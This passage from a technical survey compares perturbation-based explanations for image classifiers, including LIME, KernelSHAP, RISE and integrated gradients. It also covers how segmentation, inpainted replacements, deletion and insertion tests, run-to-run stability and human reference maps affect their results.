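Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue for Shapley values from three properties. Local accuracy requires the patch scores and a constant to add up to the classifier's output for the image. Missingness requires a score of zero for anything absent from the original, which is trivial here because every patch is present. Consistency requires that a patch's score not fall if the classifier changes so that the patch's effect grows or stays the same, whatever else is visible. Among methods that describe a prediction as a sum of patch scores, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME with its own weights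 must therefore violate local accuracy, consistency or both. With equal weights it violates only local accuracy. For the dog photograph, it predicted 0.75 when the classifier's output was 0.80. It satisfies consistency because its scores are plain averages of a patch's effects, and an average can't fall when none of its terms do.

An exact calculation for 60 patches would need the classifier's score for every possible mask. Lundberg and Lee found that a weighted linear fit like LIME's also yields Shapley values, provided it has no penalty and gives a mask with s visible patches the weight

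w(s) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of masks with s visible patches. They named the method KernelSHAP. In practice, it fits the formula to a sample of masks, as LIME does. The weight is infinite for the original image and for the fully masked one, which forces the formula to reproduce both scores exactly. For the dog photograph, KernelSHAP gives the same patch scores as LIME with equal weights, but the intercept rises from 0.05 to 0.10 and the prediction matches the classifier's 0.80.

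The patch scores agree in that example only because the rule contains no product of more than two patches. In general, KernelSHAP gives most weight to masks that LIME almost never draws. With 60 patches, about 55% of the total weight, excluding the two infinite weights, goes to masks that show at most six patches or hide at most six. A LIME mask has about a one in ten billion chance of being one of these. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compares Shapley weights with LIME's exponential weights and finds that the choice of weights significantly changes how the fit divides non-linear effects among the inputs.

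*Explaining by Removing* points out that even occlusion is a weighted fit of this kind. All the weight goes to the original image and the copies with one patch hidden. *The Query Channel* (2026) also treats LIME and KernelSHAP as ways of solving one problem, in which each mask is a measurement and the patch scores are the unknowns. On this view, the methods differ in how they sample masks and how they fit the results.

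RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) has the simplest formula of all. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a location as the classifier's average score over the masks that leave it visible:

Rⱼ = E[ f | j visible ]

Petsiuk and colleagues build each mask from a 7-by-7 grid rather than from superpixels. They keep or black out each cell with equal probability, enlarge the grid to the size of the image while softening the edges of the cells, and shift it by a random amount. They used 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50.

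With equal weights, LIME's score is 2 · (Rⱼ − E[f]). The overall average, E[f], is the same for every region, so subtracting it and doubling the result doesn't change the order. Given the same regions, masks and replacement, and enough samples, RISE and LIME would rank the regions identically.

RISE did better than LIME in a test by Petsiuk and colleagues. They deleted pixels from ImageNet photographs in the order each map ranked them and measured the area under the curve of the class probability. A low value means that the map ranked pixels the classifier relied on near the top. They also ran the test in reverse, inserting pixels into a blurred copy, where a high value is better. For ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, and LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694. They attribute LIME's weaker maps to its superpixels. That may be right, but RISE also used eight times as many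 masked images and a different replacement for the masked pixels, and the comparison does not separate these causes. The fact that RISE averages instead of fitting a line is unlikely to explain the gap.

### When every part is necessary, and when any part is enough

Suppose that only p of the d patches in an image matter, with p at least 2. A strict classifier, like the shape detector, returns 1 when all p are visible and 0 otherwise, so every part of a guitar must be visible. A lenient classifier returns 1 when at least one of the p is visible and 0 otherwise, so any single part is enough, as either dog was in the two-dog photograph. The table gives the limits, assuming equal weights and a replacement that removes the cue completely.

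| Method | Strict classifier | Lenient classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/p | 1/p |
| LIME, equal weights | 1/2^(p−1) | 1/2^(p−1) |
| RISE, patches that matter | 1/2^(p−1) | 1 |
| RISE, all other patches | 1/2^p | 1 − 1/2^p |

In the first three rows, the patches that don't matter score 0.

The occlusion scores follow because hiding one patch changes the strict classifier's output from 1 to 0 but leaves the lenient classifier's output at 1. A patch's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when the patches are revealed in random order. The strict classifier's output changes from 0 to 1 when the last of the p patches appears, and the lenient classifier's when the first appears. Every patch has the same chance of being last, and the same chance of being first, so each gets 1/p for both classifiers.

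For RISE, given that a relevant patch is visible, the strict classifier returns 1 only if the other p − 1 relevant patches are also visible, which has probability 1/2^(p−1). Given that an irrelevant patch is visible, it returns 1 only if all p relevant patches are also visible, which has probability 1/2^p. The lenient classifier always returns 1 when a relevant patch is visible. Given that an irrelevant patch is visible, it returns 1 unless all p relevant patches are hidden, so the probability is 1 − 1/2^p.

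An irrelevant patch's RISE value equals the overall average, E[f]. LIME's score for a relevant patch is twice the difference between that patch's RISE value and E[f]. This difference is 1/2^p for both classifiers, so LIME gives the relevant patches in both a score of 1/2^(p−1).

LIME's scores therefore don't show whether a classifier needs every part or only any one of them, and neither do Shapley values. R² doesn't help either, because it is p/(2^p − 1) in both cases. With three patches, the intercept is −0.25 if the classifier needs all of them and 0.5 if it needs any one. However, a picture of the highlighted patches doesn't show the intercept. With LIME's default weights, the scores differ only slightly, at about 0.26 and 0.24 when three of 60 patches are relevant. RISE's values are near 0 for one classifier and near 1 for the other, but this difference disappears if the software rescales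 each heatmap to its own minimum and maximum.

A viewer who sees three highlighted parts of a guitar would probably expect the classifier to change its answer if one of them were covered. Only the strict classifier would do so. If people can recognise the guitar from any one of the three parts, they resemble the lenient classifier in this respect, not the strict one. But both classifiers produce the same LIME map, so no comparison of that map with regions people had marked could distinguish them.

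Hiding fewer patches gives the two classifiers different scores. If each patch is visible with probability q instead of one half, a LIME fit with equal weights gives q^(p−1) for the strict classifier and (1 − q)^(p−1) for the lenient one. With three relevant patches and q = 0.9, the scores are 0.81 and 0.01. Tan and colleagues prove that, under their distance formula, weighting is equivalent to changing q, and a narrower kernel corresponds to a larger q. As q approaches 1, LIME turns into occlusion, and the scores of the lenient classifier's relevant patches approach zero, which makes those patches indistinguishable from the background. *Explaining by Removing* also warns that removing features individually can give near-zero scores to a group that is important collectively.

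One remedy is to run occlusion together with its opposite, which reveals one patch at a time in a fully masked image. Revealing a single relevant patch adds 0 for the strict classifier and 1 for the lenient one. For 60 patches, the two tests together take 122 queries, about an eighth of a default LIME run. However, both tests give zero for a classifier that needs any three of five patches, since hiding one leaves four and revealing one is not enough.

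LIME does give the patches positive scores in this case, but they add up to more than the classifier's full output range of 0 to 1. A patch changes the output only when exactly two of the other four are visible, which is true of 6 of the 16 possible masks of those four. With equal weights, each patch therefore scores 0.375, for a total of 1.875. Shapley values give each patch 0.2, for a total of 1.

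### How the number of patches changes the scores

For the strict classifier, LIME's scores for the p necessary patches add up to p/2^(p−1). The total is 1 for one or two patches, 0.75 for three, 0.31 for five and 0.06 for eight. Dividing an object into more than two necessary patches therefore lowers its total score, even though the classifier and the photograph stay the same.

This can change the order of the patches as well as their scores. Suppose the segmentation cuts a dog into six patches, and the classifier's score rises by 0.9 if all six are visible and by 0.1 if the lawn is visible. With equal weights, LIME gives each dog patch 0.9/32, or about 0.03, and the lawn 0.1, so it ranks the lawn first. Occlusion gives each dog patch 0.9 and the lawn 0.1, and the Shapley values are 0.15 for each dog patch and 0.1 for the lawn. If the segmentation had kept the dog in one piece, LIME would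 have given it 0.9. A researcher who compared the six-patch map with the regions people mark could conclude that the classifier relies mainly on the background, even though nine-tenths of its score depends on the dog.

Real classifiers are rarely this strict. Hiding a dog's paw usually lowers the score a little instead of reducing it to zero. The more gradual the loss, the closer the classifier comes to a sum of patches, which LIME describes correctly. The strict classifier is an extreme case, but it shows that LIME undervalues cues that work only in combination, and that this error grows with the number of patches they span.

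*Explaining by Removing* describes a property of Banzhaf values that seems to contradict this. If two patches are merged, the merged patch scores exactly the sum of the two. In the strict classifier with three patches, merging two of them gives a patch with a score of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. But the third patch's score also rises, from 1/4 to 1/2. Dividing a patch therefore preserves its total score but lowers the scores of the patches that work together with it.

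Shapley values always add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the scores of the original and the fully masked image, however fine the segmentation. Partly for this reason, *Explaining by Removing* considers them the most complete summary, though it concedes that the best property to have depends on the use. But they have a weakness when used to compare regions, because a part of the object can gain credit just from being segmented more finely. If the segmentation divides one of three necessary patches in two, that patch's total share rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while the share of each of the other two falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

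Some masking methods look for a single set of regions instead of assigning scores. Sarpong and Commey describe two of them. Meaningful perturbations look for a small, smooth mask whose removal lowers the prediction as much as possible, and extremal perturbations look for the best mask of a preset area. Such a search can distinguish the strict classifier from the lenient one, but the answer depends on whether the search keeps patches or removes them. The smallest set that keeps the strict classifier on contains all p patches, and the smallest set whose removal switches it off contains one. For the lenient classifier, the numbers are reversed. Whenever one patch is enough, the choice among the p is arbitrary. A map may then highlight the fretboard and leave out the body of the guitar, although the two are interchangeable for the classifier.

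### The link to integrated gradients

The formula for a linear model also connects LIME to a method that uses the network's gradients. A linear function may approximate the network between the original image and the replacement image, in which all patches are hidden. The gradient at the original image is a poor basis for this approximation because, when a network is very confident, small changes to the pixels may leave its output almost unchanged. The gradient is then close to zero even for pixels that matter.

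Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from one image to the other. For pixel u, with value xᵤ in the original and rᵤ in the replacement, the score is

IGᵤ = ( xᵤ − rᵤ ) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂f/∂xᵤ at the image (1 − α)·x + α·r ] dα

where α runs from 0 at the original to 1 at the replacement. Over all pixels, these scores add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two images, so they satisfy a form of local accuracy. If the averaged gradients take the place of the coefficients λ in the linear formula, the predicted LIME score of a patch is the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels.

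Garreau and Mardaoui tested this prediction on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from the ImageNet challenge, approximating the integral with 20 steps. For each image, they compared the patches with the highest positive LIME scores to those with the highest sums of integrated gradients. The table shows the average Jaccard index, which is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

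| Network | Images | Layers | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| small VGG-style network | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| medium VGG-style network | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| larger VGG-style network | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

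For an image with 60 patches, choosing five at random would give an index of about 0.05. An index of 0.43 corresponds to three shared patches out of five, and 0.35 to between two and three. The two methods therefore agree more than chance would predict, even for large networks, but switching from one to the other on InceptionV3 would change about half of the highlighted patches. Garreau and Mardaoui add that the patches the methods disagree on are often close together.

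The decline down the table fits the idea that deeper networks are further from linear. But the ImageNet photographs are also much larger than the CIFAR-10 images, and the segmentation settings differed, so depth may not be the only cause. Some of the disagreement could also be noise, because two runs of LIME on the same image do not agree perfectly, but the experiment did not measure how much.

The two methods also run the classifier on different images. LIME removes about half of the patches and leaves the rest intact, while integrated gradients fade all patches together. A smooth version of the strict classifier outputs the product of the visibility levels of its p patches. For this classifier, integrated gradients give each patch a score of 1/p, the same as the Shapley value, while LIME gives 1/2^(p−1). Such differences may be why Garreau and Mardaoui found that the scores differed considerably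 even when the top patches overlapped.

When the approximation is good enough, integrated gradients save time because they need 20 gradient evaluations, compared with LIME's 1,000 queries. But they require access to the network's gradients and an output that changes smoothly with the pixels. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, changes its output only in jumps. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients give every patch a score of zero, while LIME can still measure the effect of removing a patch.

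## Experiments on segmentation, replacement and random sampling

A LIME map can change while the classifier and the photograph stay the same, because the map also depends on the segmentation, the replacement and the random choice of masks. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many modified versions of LIME and sorts the problems that motivated them into five groups. The masked images may be too far from the original (locality), or the surrogate model may describe the classifier badly (fidelity). People may find the explanation hard to read (interpretability), it may change from run to run (stability), or it may take too long to compute (efficiency). Solving one problem can make another worse. For example, more queries give steadier results but take longer.

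*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) compared over 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. The choice of formula for turning the classifier's scores into a map made little difference, although most research concentrates on it. Segmentation mattered much more, and so did smoothing the scores across the borders between regions. With at most 49 regions and thousands of random masks, a LIME-style linear fit scored 25.8% on the paper's measure of faithfulness and RISE's simple average scored 25.6%. This fits the mathematical result that the two methods rank regions identically under equal conditions. It also suggests that RISE's lead over LIME in the test by Petsiuk and colleagues came from settings other than the formula.

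### Deletion and insertion tests

Pihlgren and Främling's measure combines the deletion and insertion tests, which Petsiuk and colleagues used to compare RISE with LIME. Deletion hides parts of the image, starting with the highest-ranked. Insertion, as used here, starts from a fully masked image and restores the parts in the same order. A good explanation gives a small area under the curve of the classifier's score for deletion and a large area for insertion.

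For the four-patch dog photograph, the score was 0.1 + 0.5 · head + 0.2 · body · grass. LIME ranked the head first, the body and grass tied for second, and the sky last. Hiding the patches in that order gives scores of 0.80, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, an average of 0.28. Restoring them in the same order gives 0.10, 0.60, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.80, an average of 0.58. The table compares this order with two others.

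| Order | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| head, body, grass, sky | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| head, sky, body, grass | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| sky, grass, body, head | 0.58 | 0.28 | −0.30 |

Reversing the order swaps the two results, because restoring regions from the top of a ranking produces the same images as hiding them from the bottom. The difference in the last column is Symmetric Relevance Gain, the measure Pihlgren and Främling use. A random order gives a difference of zero on average. All three numbers depend only on the order of the regions, so they can't show whether the scores themselves are the right size.

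### Whole objects as regions

DSEG-LIME takes its regions from a foundation segmentation model, a large network trained on many images to outline objects of all kinds. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) mainly uses Segment Anything (SAM), which returns overlapping regions, such as an airliner and its fuselage. DSEG-LIME discards regions smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, with parts below the objects that contain them. The objects at the top become LIME's patches, any leftover pixels join the nearest patch, and LIME runs as usual. If the user wants more detail, the method splits the highest-scoring objects into their parts and runs LIME again.

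To test it, Knab and colleagues explained the predictions of a network called EfficientNetB4 for 100 images. They tuned four standard segmentation algorithms to produce about as many regions as SAM, since the number of regions could affect the result by itself. The average was 21 per image. Each explanation used 256 masked images and highlighted up to three regions. They then counted the images whose predicted class changed when they hid the highlighted regions, and those whose class stayed the same when only these regions remained. In a third test, they hid regions from the most to the least important until the class changed, and measured the area under the curve. Separately, 87 people recruited online rated the explanations of 20 of the images from 1 to 5. These are the results for ordinary LIME:

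| Regions from | Class changes when hidden | Class survives alone | Gradual deletion (lower is better) | Share of image highlighted | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (DSEG-LIME) | 72 | 77 | 1.12 | 0.17 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 1.57 | 0.12 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 1.49 | 0.12 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 2.59 |

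DSEG-LIME clearly leads only in the first column and in the ratings. Some of the improvement in the first column may be real, because keeping a dog in one patch avoids LIME's tendency to undervalue cues that work only in combination. But hiding a whole dog will usually change the predicted class whether the classifier relies on the entire animal or just on its muzzle. A map of whole objects can therefore pass this test without showing which part mattered to the classifier.

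The experiments with smaller parts support this second explanation, because most of DSEG-LIME's advantage disappeared when the regions were parts instead of objects. When it split the top objects, the class changed in 45 images, compared with 39 for SLIC. With only the highlighted parts, the class stayed the same in 63 images, compared with 74 for SLIC, and DSEG-LIME's gradual deletion score rose to 1.29.

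The ratings measure how convincing an explanation looks, and they don't match the faithfulness results. People preferred Felzenszwalb regions to watershed regions, although watershed did slightly better on the test that hid the regions and much better on the other two. DSEG-LIME received the top rating in 60% of comparisons, which is good evidence that people like explanations made of whole objects but only weak evidence that the classifier processes the image that way.

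SAM also fails on some images. It returned a photograph of a hermit crab on sand as a single region, so LIME had nothing to compare, whereas SLIC divided the same photograph into multiple regions.

### Text boxes on scanned documents

Superpixels suit scanned documents poorly, because a page of text consists of lines, tables and margins rather than areas of similar colour. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 network to sort scanned pages into 16 types, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared superpixels with rectangular grids and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text. They filled the hidden regions with black. They measured agreement between repeated runs by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

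| Regions | Agreement between runs | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, with the rest of the page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes, with the rest cut by a 30-by-10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

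Telnoff and colleagues conclude that regions matching the structure of a document make LIME more consistent and more faithful, but their consistency results are at least as much evidence for an effect of the number of regions. The 4-by-4 grid, which ignores the content of the page, gave the most consistent rankings. Adding a fine grid to the text boxes made the rankings less consistent than those from SLIC. With fewer regions, LIME has fewer scores to estimate from the same number of masked images.

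The faithfulness results are also hard to compare across segmentations, because LIME appears to leave everything outside the boxes visible when the regions are text boxes only. If so, the insertion test starts from a page with its margins and ruled lines intact, while the other segmentations start from solid black. Treating the rest of the page as one more region cut the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18 and raised the deletion score from 0.03 to 0.36. On these averages, reversing the ranking of the regions would have given a better result. Yet this segmentation had the highest R² in the study, so a linear formula can fit the masked images relatively well and still rank the regions badly.

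The strongest argument for text boxes involves identification codes. Many of the documents carry codes specific to their type, and earlier research found that classifiers rely on them as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of them. With SLIC, a segment containing the code ranked in the top five on only five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39, because SLIC had merged it with the surrounding background. The comparison shows that segmentation can hide a small cue, but it covers only pages where the code ranked first with text boxes, so it can't show how often SLIC would reveal a code that text boxes missed.

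Here, regions that match what people recognise revealed a cue that a person sorting invoices would probably ignore. Such regions can therefore help show that a classifier and people use different cues, but they can also hide this difference if the cue is smaller than the object that contains it.

### Regions drawn by hand

*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user outline an area, such as a skin lesion, or upload a ready-made outline. The software then splits the inside and the outside into patches separately, so no patch crosses the outline, and the user chooses how many patches each contains. This is useful when a tree partly covers a car, or when a lesion fades gradually into healthy skin.

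Twenty people who answered a questionnaire rated LIMEcraft higher than LIME on every question. They particularly liked choosing their own superpixels, but disagreed about whether they would use the tool again. Hryniewska and colleagues also added random noise to ten images of handwritten digits and measured how much the maps changed. At high noise levels, LIMEcraft's maps changed less than LIME's. The experiment's design partly explains this, since the hand-drawn outline of the digit stayed fixed while LIME had to segment each noisy image again. Neither experiment tested whether the hand-drawn regions described the classifier better.

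LIMEcraft can also edit a region instead of hiding it, which helps to identify which feature of the region mattered, something a map of highlighted regions does not show. In one example, a network gave a skin lesion a 54.79% probability of being a common mole. After the researchers changed the lesion's colour, the network predicted a benign keratosis with 99.80% probability. Enlarging the lesion by a factor of 1.4 made melanoma the most probable class, at 52.86%.

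Hryniewska and colleagues warn that people won't outline a region if they don't expect it to matter or haven't noticed it. If a doctor outlines the lesion but leaves the ruler beside it in a large background region, LIME may dilute the ruler's effect, as SLIC did with the identification codes. The map would then agree with the doctor partly because the doctor chose its regions.

### Flat colours and generated content

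Masking part of a photograph with a flat colour often makes it unlike the images the classifier learned from. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, give the example of a freight car that a network recognised with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the probability to 0.391, while greying out the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. The larger drop could mean that the background matters more to the network than the car, but it could also result from the odd appearance of the masked image.

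They also ran LIME on 200 photographs and checked how the classifier labelled the 100,000 masked copies. It assigned about 20.5% of them to just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom), apparently because the grey patches created a pattern of their own. In such images, the score for the original class is often close to zero whichever patches LIME hides, which leaves little for the linear formula to explain.

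Covering an object with grey can also fail to remove the cue, because the object's outline may still be visible. Agarwal and Nguyen removed the bird from 1,000 photographs in four ways and tested whether another network, Inception-v3, could still identify it. It identified the bird correctly in 92.3% of the originals, 26.4% of the copies with a blurred bird, and 13.3% of those with a grey one. Inpainting, in which a network fills the gap with content that suits the surroundings, reduced this to 8.9%. Random noise reduced it further, to 4.4%, although it looks less natural than inpainting, so the most natural-looking replacement doesn't necessarily remove the cue best.

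LIME-G, a modified version of LIME, fills removed regions using an inpainting network called DeepFill instead of making them grey. Compared with LIME, it improved the deletion result from 0.1355 to 0.1171 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and from 0.1919 to 0.1582 on 2,000 pictures of places. Its maps also located the labelled object slightly better, with an error rate of 26.55% instead of 28.05%. The location test measures agreement with a box drawn around the object, so a map that faithfully showed a classifier's use of the background would fail it.

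On a third measure, the saliency metric, LIME-G did no better than LIME. This metric crops the image to the smallest rectangle that contains the highlighted area, enlarges the crop and classifies it. If the crop covers a fraction a of the image and the class gets a probability p, the result is

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Lower scores are better, so a good map leads to a small crop that the classifier still recognises. Agarwal and Nguyen suggest that LIME and LIME-G scored similarly because both use superpixels, and their most important pixels may lie in the same superpixels.

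In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) used a newer inpainting network, LaMa, in a method they call LILI. They first tested whether a better flat colour would be enough. For a photograph of a plaster, they tried eight replacements, including black, the mean colour of the image and the mean colour of the neighbouring patches. LIME did not rank the plaster first with any of them, but LILI did.

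LILI also hides a margin of a few pixels around each patch. Superpixels often leave a thin rim of the object outside the patch, and LaMa can use that rim to rebuild the object. In one photograph, LaMa restored three rose hips that LIME was supposed to have removed. With a wider mask, LaMa filled the gap with background, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

Lindl and colleagues checked how natural the masked images were by comparing 50,000 of them with 10,000 real photographs. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of the features that an Inception network finds in two sets of images. Lower values mean more similar sets. LILI scored 6.7, LIME with its default colours 30.5, and LIME-G 56.5. LIME-G's older inpainting network produced images less like real photographs than flat colours did. The comparison used a reimplementation of LIME-G, so the original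 may do better.

LILI's gain in explanation quality was smaller than its gain in realism. Its best version, with a three-pixel margin, had a mean saliency score of −1.816 on 100 photographs, compared with −1.625 for LIME. The difference is equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller at the same class probability. Scores varied widely between photographs, and the researchers compared four margins on the same photographs, so some of the best margin's lead may be due to chance. An explanation took about 12 seconds with LILI and 4 with LIME.

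With inpainting, a contribution score also has a different meaning, because it compares the original patch with a likely replacement generated by the network. If the rest of a bicycle is visible, the network may fill a hidden wheel with another wheel, and the score will be close to zero even if the classifier relies on wheels. Agarwal and Nguyen found images like this, where the class probability stayed high whatever LIME-G removed. They also found that DeepFill could replace a bird with plausible background, but added feathers and beaks to the scene when only the bird was visible. LIME hides about half of all patches at random, so the network sometimes has to do this harder task.

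### The objection to deletion tests

Deletion and insertion tests evaluate a map using the same unnatural images that may have distorted it. If black or grey patches lower the score on their own, the deletion curve drops quickly for almost any map. In the document study, for example, Quickshift had a deletion result of 0.07, lower than SLIC's and seemingly excellent, but its insertion result was just 0.08. The classifier's confidence fell as soon as much of the page was hidden, regardless of the order in which regions were removed. Pihlgren and Främling add that each test may rank the same explanations differently when the replacement changes, for example from a random colour to inpainted content.

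They recommend taking the difference between insertion and deletion. Unnatural images affect both curves, so the difference removes some of their effect. It is 0.007 for quickshift, hardly better than a random order, and 0.285 for SLIC. The difference can't correct for everything, though, because the two curves pass through different images, and some combinations of masked regions may confuse the classifier more than others.

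LIME-G did better than LIME in the deletion test, even though the test replaced pixels with grey, as LIME had done. A map made with grey patches may have an unfair advantage in a test that also uses grey, but that would have helped LIME, so it can't explain LIME-G's better result.

Researchers could also change the images used for the test. The saliency metric uses an enlarged crop instead of flat colours, but the crop's altered proportions are unusual too. Knab and colleagues suggest filling the hidden areas with generated content, which would make the result depend on the inpainting network. Retraining the classifier on masked images would make such images familiar to it, but the results would then apply to a different classifier. Since each option has its own bias, an improvement is more convincing if it appears with several replacements than with a single colour.

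### Repeating the same explanation

Even with the segmentation and the replacement fixed, LIME draws new random masks each time it runs. Lindl and colleagues ran each method ten times on each of 100 photographs, keeping the superpixels the same. For each photograph, they took the ten patches with the largest average scores, ignoring the sign, and measured how well the runs agreed on their order. Their measure was Kendall's W. For m runs that each rank n patches, it is

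W = 12S / ( m² · (n³ − n) )

S is the sum of the squared differences between each patch's total rank over all the runs and the average of these totals. W is 1 when the runs agree completely, which puts the totals as far apart as possible, and 0 when every patch has the same total.

Suppose two runs rank three patches 1, 2, 3 and a third run ranks them 1, 3, 2. The patches' rank totals are 3, 7 and 8, with an average of 6. S, the sum of the squared differences from that average, is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, and W is 12 · 14 / (9 · 24), or 0.78. Without ties, the average Spearman correlation between pairs of runs is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of runs.

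| Method | Mean Kendall's W | Equivalent average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.889 | 0.88 |
| LILI | 0.852 | 0.84 |
| LIME-G | 0.723 | 0.69 |

Ten random rankings would give a W of about 0.1, so all three methods were far more consistent than chance. Lindl and colleagues suggest two reasons why inpainting made the rankings less consistent. The content that an inpainting network generates for a patch depends on which other patches are hidden, whereas LIME always replaces a patch with the same colour. The widened masks also overlap, so hiding one patch alters its neighbours.

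Agarwal and Nguyen had found the opposite. They ran LIME and LIME-G five times on each of 1,000 photographs, with 500 masked images per run. With 50 superpixels, the average Spearman correlation between maps was 0.57 for LIME and 0.67 for LIME-G. With 150, it was 0.16 and 0.38. The two experiments used different classifiers, replacement colours and numbers of masked images, and Agarwal and Nguyen compared whole maps instead of ten leading patches. Any of these differences could explain the reversal. Neither replacement is more repeatable in general, because the result also depends on the kind of photograph. LIME-G was steadier mostly for scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, and LIME for birds and medium-sized objects.

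A map can have a high W and still be unfaithful. A program that always highlighted the centre of the picture would have perfect agreement without using the classifier at all. For LIME, agreement between runs means that the scores are close to the values they would reach with unlimited masks, but those values can mislead. In the two-dog photograph, they imply that hiding one dog would lower the classifier's score, when it would not. Replacing a patch with a flat colour that resembles it also gives the patch a misleadingly low score in every run. In the LILI experiments, LIME had the most repeatable rankings and the worst mean saliency score. Low agreement is more informative, because if two runs order the patches differently, at least one of them must differ from the order that unlimited masks would give.

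Researchers have developed several variants of LIME to make its results steadier. S-LIME uses a statistical test to decide how many masked images it needs. GLIME, by Tan and colleagues, draws masks closer to the original image instead of relying on weights. SLICE removes patches whose apparent effect is unreliable and adapts how it alters the image. BayLIME combines the fit with prior knowledge about which patches are likely to matter. Using the same prior in every run makes the maps agree more even if the prior is wrong, so BayLIME's repeatability depends partly on information from outside the classifier.

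Knab and colleagues compared LIME with S-LIME, GLIME and BayLIME and found that the choice of method made almost no difference to stability. They repeated each explanation 16 times, and the average standard deviation was 0.010 to 0.012 for every combination of method and segmentation. They had switched off BayLIME's prior, and with only about 21 regions per image there was little instability to remove. Only segmentation made a large difference. When they ran SLICE eight times on 50 images, the scores of 31.3 quickshift patches per image changed sign on average, compared with 2.6 SAM regions. Quickshift produced many more patches, and most of them probably had scores close to zero.

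The number of masked images has a similar effect. In Pihlgren and Främling's comparison, the linear fit scored 6.8% with 50 random masks, because it had to estimate up to 49 region scores and an intercept from 50 results. RISE's average, which estimates each region separately, reached 16.0% with the same masks. With 400 masks, the linear fit rose to 24.1%, and 4,000 or 8,000 masks added less than two percentage points. A few hundred masks therefore gave most of the benefit on this test for an image with about 50 regions. An image with several hundred superpixels would need many more.

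## Comparisons with regions people mark or look at

Deletion and insertion tests compare a LIME map with the classifier it explains. To compare the map with the regions people mark or look at, researchers need a human reference map of the same image and a measure of how closely the two maps match. The choice of reference map and the choice of measure can each change the result considerably, even if the classifier and the LIME map stay the same.

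### Collecting human reference maps

The most direct method is to ask people to outline the important part of an image. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) had ten people do this with a tablet and stylus for 100 ImageNet photographs, five from each of 20 categories. They added the ten outlines together, so a pixel counts for more if more people included it. They also cut the drawings to exact contours to correct for unsteady hands. If these were the contours of the objects, this step would also have removed any surroundings that participants included on purpose.

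The instructions were to outline the area most important for recognising the object, or the portion without which the participant could not recognise it. These can be different areas. For example, someone might be able to recognise a guitar from either its neck or its body. If they consider the neck more important, they may outline only the neck under the first criterion. Under the second, they would have to outline both, because they could still recognise the guitar with only the neck removed.

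Mohseni and Ragan collected the outlines without showing anyone an explanation. Researchers can instead show people finished maps to rate or correct, as Knab and colleagues did for DSEG-LIME. Mohseni and Ragan warn that seeing a map may bias people's judgement of what matters. Ratings also apply only to the maps shown, whereas researchers can use outlines to test any method.

Marking images online produces far larger collections. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) reports that Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues gathered nearly half a million maps for ImageNet through an experiment called ClickMe. They found that the marked features helped people categorise images at a glance more than merely conspicuous features did.

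Eye-tracking software blurs the recorded fixations into a heatmap, which depends on the viewer's task. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) includes three sets of recordings that illustrate this. For birds, 25 people without expert knowledge compared photographs of two similar species, then had three seconds to classify a photograph of one of them. For chest X-rays, a single radiologist read 1,083 images without knowing the patients' histories. For faces, 20 people looked at 120 photographs for three seconds each and had no task, so these recordings show what attracts the eye in a face, which may not be what people need to recognise an expression.

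Even during a recognition task, people may not look longest at the decisive cue. Duong, Johny and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions* that an expert may spot the key sign of a disease immediately and spend the remaining time searching for less obvious ones.

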